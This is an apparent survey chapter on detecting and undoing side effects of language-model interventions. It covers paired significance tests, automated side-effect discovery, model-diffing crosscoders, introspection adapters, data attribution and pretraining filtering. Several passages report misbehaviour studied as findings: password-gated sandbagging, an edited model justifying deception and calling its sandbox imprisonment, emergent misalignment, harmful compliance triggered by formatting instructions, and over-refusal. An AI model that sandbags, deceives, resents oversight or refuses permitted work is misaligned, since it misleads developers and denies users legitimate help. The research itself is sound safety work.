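| Method | Loss needed for an alarm | Verdict on a 3-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the two intervals overlap | 4.4 points | Pass |
| Test the difference as if the models had answered different questions | 3.1 points | Pass, narrowly |
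| Test the difference question by question | 1.6 points | Alarm |

With this much agreement between the models, the overlap rule would detect a true 3-point loss only about 4% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the question-by-question method for any comparison of two models. The method requires no extra testing, but it does require the result for each question, and published reports often give only the averages.

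Pairing removes the noise that comes from the choice of questions. A model may still answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets half the questions right on a 164-question test. The standard error of a single score is about 4 points, but with both pairing and averaging, the standard error of a comparison can fall to 1 or 2 points.

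### Showing that there was no harm

As with the 93 medical prompts, a small test can fail to rule out a serious loss. Suppose a developer uses 100 questions, and the changed model fails 8 that the original solved and solves 3 that the original failed. The measured loss is 5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.4 to a loss of 11.4. A developer who accepts every model without a statistically significant loss would accept this one. That rule also gives developers a reason to use small tests, since a smaller test is less likely to show a significant loss.

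A better method puts the burden of proof on the intervention. The developer decides before the experiment how large a loss ε is acceptable, and then accepts the model only if

d + 1.645 × SE(d) < ε,

where d is the measured loss. The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, so the model passes only when the data rule out a loss as large as ε. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With a tolerance of 2 points, both of the models above fail. A model that lost 55 of the GSM8K questions and gained 50 would pass, because its loss is 0.4 points and the upper limit is 1.7.

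The same formula gives the required sample size. Suppose the intervention does no harm and the two models differ on 9% of questions, as in the first example. To have an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 2 points, the developer needs about 1,400 questions, slightly more than GSM8K has. A tolerance of 1 point requires about 5,600.

Developers usually run many tests, which creates a further problem. If an intervention is harmless and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

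1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 must meet a threshold of 0.25%. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction. The problem grows when researchers test many interventions against many behaviours in a cross-effect matrix, since 10 interventions and 20 behaviours make 200 tests and about 10 expected false alarms.

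For non-inferiority tests, the problem is reversed, because adding tests makes a harmless model more likely to fail. If a model has to pass all 20 tests, a harmful one has at most a 5% chance of passing, because it must pass the test that measures its fault. This limit holds for any number of tests, so no correction is necessary. But a harmless model with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests passes all of them only about 1% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs roughly 2.5 times as many questions. A developer who can't run that many has to choose the few behaviours that matter most and accept weaker evidence about the others.

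All these calculations assume that the standard errors are right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the GSM8K example, the ±2.2 points would be between ±3.6 and ±5.4. One common cause is treating paraphrases of a question as separate questions, which can be fixed by resampling whole questions, together with their paraphrases, when estimating the error.

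The same work describes two checks on the measuring method. In a null test, the researcher compares two samples of answers from the same model, and a sound method should find no difference. A positive control is a model with a known change, which the method should detect. Both checks take little compute compared with training a model. Without them, it is hard to know whether a result of "no difference" means the intervention changed nothing or the test missed the change.

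### Finding side effects nobody thought to test

Tests miss side effects on behaviours they don't cover, however good the statistics. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a pipeline that compares free-form text from two models and describes the differences in plain language.

In the first step of the pipeline, both models answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings, so that differences in the text come from the models rather than the subject. The prompts come from three existing collections. Persona has 135 categories of statements about values and personality, and the model answers whether it would say each one. BOLD has the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Pope and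 colleagues kept the Persona categories and grouped the other prompts by meaning, into 50 groups for BOLD and 15 for TruthfulQA.

For each group of prompts, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a hypothesis of at most 100 words about how the answers differ in content. For a group of prompts about actors, the hypothesis was that the original model wrote about their film careers while the changed model described them as political figures.

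A second language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then tests the hypothesis on answers to prompts that were not used to write the hypothesis. It sees the hypothesis and one answer at a time, without the name of the model that wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The hypothesis is scored by its AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the changed model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the ratings separate the two models' answers perfectly.

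Because there are up to 135 hypotheses per collection, some would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which orders the p-values of M hypotheses from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/M) × 0.05,

and accepts the first i hypotheses. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted ones at or below 5%. It is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which suits a search for leads. Finally, GPT-5 sorts the validated hypotheses into themes for a human reader, a step with no statistical check of its own.

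Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline can find real changes by deliberately introducing some. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model under a hidden instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power. They ran this comparison four times for each of 36 personas and counted only hypotheses from prompts about subjects other than the persona. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. With the Hindu persona, for example, the model referred to the Vedas and dharma in answers about same-sex attraction.

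Some personas were much harder to find. Only 10% of groups revealed opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model rarely expressed that view even when instructed to. The planted changes were also large, with an average AUC of 0.94, whereas the real interventions Pope and colleagues studied had averages between 0.58 and 0.74. So the check shows that the pipeline finds obvious changes from indirect prompts, but gives little evidence of how many subtle ones it misses.

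### What the pipeline found in three real interventions

Pope and colleagues examined three pairs of models. For reasoning distillation, they compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. For knowledge editing, they made ten factual edits to Llama-3-8B with ROME, which changes a fact by altering one of the model's weight matrices. For unlearning, they used a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

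| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

These counts depend on the sensitivity of each test as well as the damage done, and the tests differed in sensitivity. Pope and colleagues used 120 ratings per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. This difference may partly explain why editing has more validated hypotheses than distillation on BOLD. The low counts for unlearning are more convincing because its test was the most sensitive.

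As expected, the distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on topic. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently and more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own. Pope and colleagues suggest that these traits came from DeepSeek's model along with the reasoning. However, plain Llama-3.1-8B has had no chat training, so almost any training on assistant-like text might have had a similar effect. A control model trained on ordinary chat answers without the long reasoning would distinguish between the two explanations.

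The standard Persona score can miss side effects, because two models can agree with a statement equally often and still give very different answers. The score is the probability that a model's next word is "Yes" rather than "No" when it is asked whether it agrees with a statement. After knowledge editing, the score changed by only about 0.015 on average across the 135 categories, but the pipeline validated 41 differences on the same collection. The size of the score change in a category also had almost no correlation with how well the pipeline could tell the models apart there.

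Some of the differences can be traced to the edits. In one edit, an 18th-century theatre director was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died, and another edit involved Tajikistan. The edited model then mentioned Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and described American entertainers as exiles, prisoners or winners of human-rights awards. The hypothesis about actors had an AUC of 0.88. The edited model also tended to turn ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, which Pope and colleagues tentatively attribute to the question format of the edits. The edits had gone fairly well by the usual measures. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 36% to 98%, and the average score for leaving similar facts unchanged was 80%.

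The more alarming findings rest on weaker evidence. One validated hypothesis was that the edited model was more willing to justify deception. Another was that it described a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as imprisonment, whereas the original treated it as a safety tool. Both hypotheses had an AUC of only 0.58. Each also combined several differences, and such a hypothesis can pass validation because of just one of them. For example, the deception hypothesis also mentioned religious and psychological language, which may have been what distinguished the edited model from the original. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that validation doesn't establish every clause of a hypothesis.

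The number of validated differences depends on the model that does the rating. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and kept their default settings, the number for knowledge editing on Persona fell from 41 to 9, and five variants of the settings gave between 16 and 29. The exact count is therefore unreliable, but the results still support the finding that editing had effects the Persona score missed. All the raters they tried ranked distillation as the largest change and unlearning as the smallest.

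In the unlearning case, side effects appeared with only one kind of prompt. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter gave no detectably different answers to the Persona prompts, which ask about values and personality. But when it completed the BOLD prompts, which are unfinished sentences about people and organisations, it more often left blanks, used generic filler or got facts wrong. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. A developer who used only the Persona prompts would have missed these side effects, which were mild, with a highest AUC of 0.64.

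Pope and colleagues take the absence of findings on Persona as evidence that the pipeline doesn't produce false positives. A null test comparing two samples from the same model would show this more directly, because the unlearned model does differ from the original. The pipeline also examines typical answers of at most 112 tokens, so it would probably miss a rare failure or one that develops over a conversation.

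Language model fees were about $0.09 per hypothesis, or roughly $18 for all 200, excluding the cost of generating the answers. At that price, a developer can run the pipeline after every significant update. Its output is probably best used as a list of candidate side effects. For each one that matters, the developer can write a specific test with new prompts and apply the paired comparison and tolerance described above.

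### Comparing the insides of two models

Researchers can also look for unexpected effects by comparing activations instead of text. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) proposed MNEME, a method that does this without access to the data used for the intervention.

MNEME uses a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns from two models at once. Both models process the same text, here about 200 million tokens of general writing or chat. At one layer, the crosscoder takes the original model's activations a and the changed model's activations a′ and converts them into one list of features z, of which only a few are active at a time. It then reconstructs each model's activations from the same features with a separate decoder:

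â = zD, â′ = zD′.

Training minimises the total error ‖a − â‖² + ‖a′ − â′‖². If a feature contributes much to reconstructing the original model and little to reconstructing the changed one, the intervention has suppressed it; if the reverse is true, the intervention has amplified it. A language model then describes each feature from the passages that activate it most and assigns it a category such as "religion". The categories of the features that changed are the predicted side effects. MNEME needs the finished model, so it predicts side effects after the change is made but before a benchmark is run.

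Kassem and colleagues made three models forget hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, then checked which MMLU subjects had lower scores. They measured accuracy as the agreement between these subjects and the ones MNEME flagged. The paper's abstract gives this accuracy as up to 95%, but the detailed results give between 92% and 98% for the three models.

MNEME's accuracy includes the subjects it correctly identifies as unaffected, so if most subjects are unaffected, accuracy can be high even when MNEME misses many real side effects. For a model trained on insecure code, it had an accuracy of 92.2% on the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but it found only 63% of the subjects that had got worse.

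Kassem and colleagues also tested whether MNEME could find features related to harmful behaviour. Its accuracy was 68.2% for emergent misalignment, 82.2% for a model trained to be absolutely obedient, and 92.9% for a model trained on ordinary instructions, which can also weaken refusals. In the last case, GPT-4o did slightly better (94.1%) by guessing the likely effects from the kind of training. In all three tests, precision was 100% and the other figures imply that accuracy equalled recall (the share of real effects found), which is possible only if the answer key contained no negative cases. A method that flagged everything would therefore have scored 100%. These results show that MNEME finds many harmful features, but not that it can tell them from harmless ones.

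A crosscoder can also miss features that only one model has, because its training favours shared features. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a version that reserves some features for each model, allowing comparisons between models from different companies. In a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the tool found a feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Suppressing this feature led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the tool found a feature for refusing copyright requests. Amplifying it made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

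These steering experiments provide causal evidence that the features affect behaviour, whereas MNEME provides no such evidence for the categories it flags. The evidence was weaker for some features than for others. Amplifying a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama changed the model's answers, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The researchers found the Communist Party feature in five out of five attempts and the American one in four out of five. The main difficulty is that a comparison can produce thousands of features, of which only a few matter, so someone still has to decide which to examine. Anthropic suggests that the tool might have caught the sycophancy in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o before release, but the researchers had not yet applied it to any frontier model.

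### Training models to report their own changes

Asking the changed model what is different about it would be simpler, but models are bad at answering this without training, so researchers have begun to train them for it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of a model, each trained to have a known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. It then trains one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy state its own behaviour. The same adapter has to work for all the copies, so it can't just memorise one answer, and the researchers test it on copies that were not used to train it.

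In those experiments, models report a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into them, which by definition is not a side effect. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies 213 downloaded versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes. The researchers gave each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and had a language model score how far the answers complied, from 1 to 5. The change in average score from the original model showed whether the version had become safer, riskier or neither in each category. The researchers then trained adapters so that the models could report this change. The paper's own adapter design processes the output of the original weights and the contribution of the fine-tuning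 separately, so the adapter can use the difference directly.

For categories and models that were not in the training data, the Qwen models gave the right direction 22.3% of the time without an adapter, which is worse than guessing among three options, and 56.3% of the time with the new adapter. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48.4%, so the adapter beat this baseline by about 8 points. For Gemma, the adapter barely beat the baseline, at 51.9% against 51.0%. Accuracy was higher for familiar categories in new models, where the Qwen adapters reached 72.6% against a baseline of 64.6%.

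Simple probes on the same models' activations were competitive with the self-reports. On average, the probes scored higher when the categories were new but the models were familiar, and lower when both were new. Yoshida and colleagues accept that classification alone doesn't demonstrate a clear practical advantage for self-reports. However, the adapters can also describe what changed. Another language model compared these descriptions with reference descriptions and rated them much better than those from the unprepared models.

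All 13 categories concern compliance with harmful requests. A model reported as "safer" could therefore have started to refuse too much, and the adapters weren't trained to report lost skills or changes in tone. For now, these reports could help a developer decide which of many fine-tuned models to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

A self-report may also go out of date as the developer continues to train the model. Guo and colleagues investigated this with questions such as whether Qwen3-8B would change its answer to an MMLU question if a hint were removed from the prompt. Training the model on correct explanations of its original behaviour shifted that behaviour somewhat. To limit the shift, they added a KL penalty like the one Zhao and colleagues used against the spread of goblins.

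With the penalty, the model's explanations usually matched its new behaviour, although all the training examples described the old one. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that depended on who was telling the story, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. With it, they also tracked the model's behaviour when Guo and colleagues changed it through further training, with no new examples of correct explanations. But each question named the part of the prompt that might matter, so a developer would already need to suspect the right cue.

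## When does removing or relabelling training data remove the behaviour?

Changing the training data removes a behaviour if identifiable examples taught it, the developer can find nearly all of them, and the model didn't already have the behaviour before that stage of training. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results because their cases differed on these points. In one, removing 8% of the preference data cut a harmful behaviour by more than half. In the other, removing up to 25% of the fine-tuning data rarely worked better than removing random examples. Both studies used OLMo, a family of language models from the research institute AllenAI, which publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints so that outsiders can change the data and repeat the training.

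### Finding the responsible examples

OpenAI could use a text search to find the training examples that mentioned goblins, but most behaviours have no keyword to search for. Training data attribution therefore scores every example, using one of three main approaches.

Gradient-based methods estimate how the behaviour would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. For a training example z and a measure φ of the behaviour, the influence is

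I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z with respect to the weights, and ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Counting z a little more would move the weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), and the product with ∇φ converts this movement into a change in behaviour. With billions of weights, nobody can compute H exactly. Researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC, or leave H out and simply compare the directions of the two gradients.

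Probe-based methods instead find a direction in the model's activations that represents the behaviour, then score each example by how strongly the activations for its answer point in that direction. In the third approach, a language model judge reads every example and rates how much it displays or encourages the behaviour. This requires no access to the trained model, but the judge can only find examples whose connection to the behaviour is visible in the text.

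Influence functions, the classic gradient-based method, tend to pick out training examples that share words with the test answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recommended buying a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Influence functions traced this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues instead measured each example's influence on the model's activation along a direction for "evil". The highest-scoring groups of examples then concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

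They also showed how this method relates to simple probes. If one treats H as the identity matrix and ignores how the weights affect the activations, the influence on a concept reduces roughly to

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a is the activation vector, y is the training answer to prompt x, and y′ is the answer the model would currently give. This score is called the projection difference. Leaving out the second term gives an even cheaper score, the vector filter v · a(x, y). Its weakness is that an example can score high even if the model would already have given that answer, in which case training on it changes little.

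For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time needed to approximate H. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Concept Influence, the slowest method, did best on all four datasets. The vector filter did well on bad medical advice but sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were wrong solutions to maths problems, presumably because mathematical errors don't resemble evil behaviour. They therefore recommend probes when the training data resembles the situations in which the behaviour appears, and gradients when it doesn't.

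### A harmful habit from preference training

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire's own account of its study, examined a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it sometimes complied if the request included a harmless formatting instruction. For example, without a formatting instruction, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both before and after preference training. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the model complied in 95% of attempts after preference training. The average compliance rate across 120 user requests of this form was 7.6%.

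To trace the habit to the data, Xiao and Aranguri proceeded as follows.

1. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests, and kept the 150 for which only the later checkpoint complied, and only with a formatting instruction.
2. For each request p, they ran the harmful answer r₁ and a refusal r₀ through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the activations at layer 20 over each answer. The behaviour difference vector is v = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀), and the mean of the 150 vectors is the probe.
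3. For each pair in the preference data, they computed a datapoint difference vector in the same way, d = ā(p, r⁺) − ā(p, r⁻), where r⁺ is the preferred answer and r⁻ the rejected one.
4. They scored each pair by the cosine similarity between the two vectors, v · d / (‖v‖ ‖d‖), which runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that training on the pair pushes the model towards the habit.
5. They ranked all 378,341 pairs, removed the top ones or swapped their labels, and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint.

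Before using the probe, the researchers tested it by steering, adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations. This raised compliance from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction, but had little effect on those without one. The probe therefore represented the habit of complying with harmful requests that have a formatting instruction, rather than harmfulness in general.

In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. AllenAI generated answers with a pool of 20 models, GPT-4o graded them against a rubric, and the highest-graded answer became the preferred one. A grader that rewards following instructions will presumably sometimes rank a compliant answer above a refusal, especially when the request includes detailed style instructions.

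### What filtering and swapping cost

Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful compliance by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. The random rows in the table show how much of each reduction comes from altering any 30,000 pairs.

| Preference data | Harmful compliance | GSM8K | IFEval | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier checkpoint) | near 0% | 53.8% | 65.2% | 14.4% |
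| All pairs | 7.6% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.7% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% |
| Top 30,000 pairs removed | 2.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 random pairs swapped | 5.0% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |
| Top 30,000 pairs swapped | 1.7% | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |

Filtering had no measurable effect on mathematics or instruction following. It raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 17 of 250 to 23, but removing random pairs raised it to 22. All 24 models that Xiao and Aranguri retrained on altered data, across every method and size, refused more often than the model trained on all pairs, so that model's low count may be due to chance.

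Swapping lowered GSM8K scores by about 4 points and raised over-refusal to 28 prompts. Swapping random pairs did nearly the same damage, so the cause was probably the reversal of 30,000 preferences, whichever pairs they were, rather than what the model learned about refusal. Random swaps also cut harmful compliance by about a third, so choosing the right pairs explains only part of the 78% reduction. A developer who wants the larger reduction could swap only the pairs that are clearly mislabelled.

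One of the five top-ranked pairs concerned a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the others were comic or sexual stories and a crude joke. A model trained to refuse these may also refuse ordinary satire, and none of these benchmarks tests for that. A few dozen requests for parodies and rude limericks would be enough to test it.

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with a gradient-based method called LESS and with a judge that rated the toxicity of both answers in each pair. When each method removed only 3,000 pairs, the judge and LESS did better, with rates of harmful behaviour of 3.5% and 3.8%, compared with 5.1% for the probe. When each removed 30,000, the probe did best, at 2.9%, compared with 3.6% for the judge and 5.8% for LESS. Small differences in these figures mean little, because removing random pairs gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%. Retraining alone can therefore shift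 the result by more than a percentage point, and the published error margins don't include that variation.

The probe took 12 hours on an H100 chip to rank the whole dataset, which cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours, or $320, and the judge cost $500 in fees. But the $30 doesn't include building the probe. For that, the researchers generated and scored 100 answers per request from each checkpoint, both with and without a formatting instruction. Over 8,000 requests, that came to 3.2 million answers, more than four times as many as the judge read to rank the dataset. The probe is therefore cheap mainly for a developer who already has examples of the behaviour, or who wants to search several datasets for it.

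The largest reduction in harmful compliance came from removing whole sources of data. For each of the 20 models that had written answers, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its preferred answers appeared among the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing an answer from the four models with the highest shares. This lowered harmful compliance to 1.2%, a reduction of 84% by Goodfire's figure, with no loss on GSM8K, the only capability benchmark they report for this test. They ranked the pairs with a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately and takes the best match. When they used the ordinary probe to choose the four models, harmful compliance was 2.3%.

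Dropping four of the 20 models would remove about 37% of all pairs if the models had contributed equally. Each ranking method picked a different set of four, yet dropping any of these sets cut harmful compliance by more than half. Without a control that drops four models at random, it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from identifying the worst sources.

Xiao and Aranguri also looked for behaviours without specifying them in advance, by grouping random user prompts and preference pairs whose vectors were similar. The groups showed that preference training had taught the model to put headings in bold, give longer replies to greetings and comply with some harmful requests. Goodfire doesn't claim that this method would have identified the role of formatting instructions, which the researchers had noticed while reading user prompts.

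### The failure on OLMo 3

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee report trying the same kind of repair on ordinary habits of a chatbot. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses more selected data. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from AllenAI's own dataset and chose seven behaviours that became more common:

- using bold type and other formatting
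- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal views
- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with a probe, a judge, EK-FAC and an activation-based method inspired by the work on OLMo 2. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number of random examples. Targeted removal worked clearly and consistently better only for refusal. For "both sides", they also removed increasing amounts of data, following the judge's ranking, and the behaviour declined no faster than with random removal.

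Removing the examples that the probe had linked to ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model's scores on all the other behaviours were also like those of the model before fine-tuning. It had hardly learned to act as an assistant. If Rosser and Lee had measured only the target behaviour, they could have mistaken this failed training run for a precise fix.

The attribution methods worked when the cause was known. As a control, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

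| Method of removal | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation-based | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

This is an easy test, because half of the data was bad and all the bad data came from one recognisable source. It rules out a broken pipeline as the explanation for the other results, but it doesn't show that the methods could find a few dozen relevant examples among 25,000.

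Two further experiments didn't depend on attribution. In the first, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. All the behaviours except refusal still became more common, although bold type and validating feelings increased less than with the full data. Coding problems contain almost nothing about politics or users' feelings, so the model can't have needed examples of those behaviours. In the second, they deleted every bold marker from the training data, but the retrained model used bold type in as many answers as before.

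To save money, they used only 1% of AllenAI's dataset, left out very long examples and trained an adapter instead of all the weights. The resulting model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for AllenAI's published version. Each behaviour had only 100 test questions, so they could have missed a modest advantage over random removal. With the full dataset, the model might also learn some of these habits from the examples themselves.

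Removing 2,500 examples made no difference to validating feelings, even though only about 50 examples in the dataset (0.2%) contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid". However, for this behaviour the judge was instructed to ignore each example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference, so it may have missed some of the 50. Deleting them by keyword would have been a cleaner test. The bold-type experiment was that kind of test, and it also failed to remove the behaviour.

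### Taught or merely elicited

Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning teaches some behaviours but only elicits others. OLMo 3's mid-training data already included instructions, reasoning and some of the material later reused for fine-tuning, so the model could have learned the character of a chatbot, including its habits, before fine-tuning. On this account, any training that makes the model act as an assistant brings out all of those habits, and deleting examples of one from the fine-tuning data does not remove it.

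They tested this by starting the earlier model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which made it behave more like an assistant without any training. For some behaviours, adding the word and excluding unusable answers closed the entire gap to the fine-tuned model. Adding the word didn't increase refusal at all. Refusal was also the behaviour that coding data didn't produce, and it returned when they added the top-ranked refusal examples to that data. Every test indicated that fine-tuning had taught the model to refuse.

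Validating feelings fits this account less well. Rosser and Lee cut off responses from AllenAI's finished model just before it would have validated a user's feelings, and had the earlier model continue them. The earlier model tended not to validate the feelings, which suggests that fine-tuning taught this behaviour too, yet filtering didn't remove it. Another possible explanation they offer is that many examples each contribute a little, so there is no small set to delete. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training, particularly for this behaviour. They present the whole account as a hypothesis.

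The preference data taught OLMo 2 its harmful habit. The earlier checkpoint almost never complied, and removing particular pairs had a much larger effect than removing random ones. Preference data may also make attribution easier. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the topic and leaves the difference that training reinforces. A supervised fine-tuning example has no rejected answer to subtract.

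A behaviour can also be hard to filter out when so many examples teach it that the filter has to catch almost all of them. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate, and removing the most influential 20% lowered it only to 40%, because a small part of the data was enough to cause the misalignment. Training on a random 5%, or about 300 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as the full set, and training on a selection of the weakest 5% could still produce a rate of 20%.

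This may also explain why the two groups disagree about the best method. In Rosser and Lee's control, the judge did best and EK-FAC did little better than chance. Paulo and colleagues also tried an even mixture of good and bad advice. A safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly, yet filtering with EK-FAC worked at least as well. They removed only a fraction of the bad examples, so choosing the most damaging ones helped. Rosser and Lee removed as many examples as there were bad ones, so finding all the bad ones mattered most.

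Paulo and colleagues found that the most damaging examples differ between models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice, and it was sometimes negative for careers and education. A developer therefore can't rely on scores someone else computed with another model. It is also unclear what makes an example damaging. The influential examples were more often overconfident and plainly wrong, but selecting examples by these traits worked less well than selecting them by influence.

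Redundancy in the training data makes filtering weak, but it also means that filtering does little harm to general ability. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest also gave a benchmark score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8. Part of this reduction may come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

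Before running attribution, a developer can fine-tune a kind of placebo model on data that can't contain the behaviour, such as coding problems, which takes less compute. If the behaviour appears anyway, removing examples from the original fine-tuning data is unlikely to help, and the developer needs to look at an earlier training stage or try another kind of intervention. If it doesn't appear, something in the original data is probably causing it.

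### Keeping a topic out of pretraining

A developer can try to keep a model from learning certain information by filtering it out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with information related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered data.

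The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or 8.4% of the main pretraining data. A milder version, used for the last stage of training, passed documents that met this criterion to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. To keep the comparison fair, the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

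The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The reduction in hazardous knowledge lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

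Filtering didn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's activations on harmful material, did help. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried the equivalent of relabelling, by adding documents with false information about the hazardous topics. This often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, perhaps because even false documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

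Removing whole documents also removes harmless text, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which they either kept in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this reduced knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

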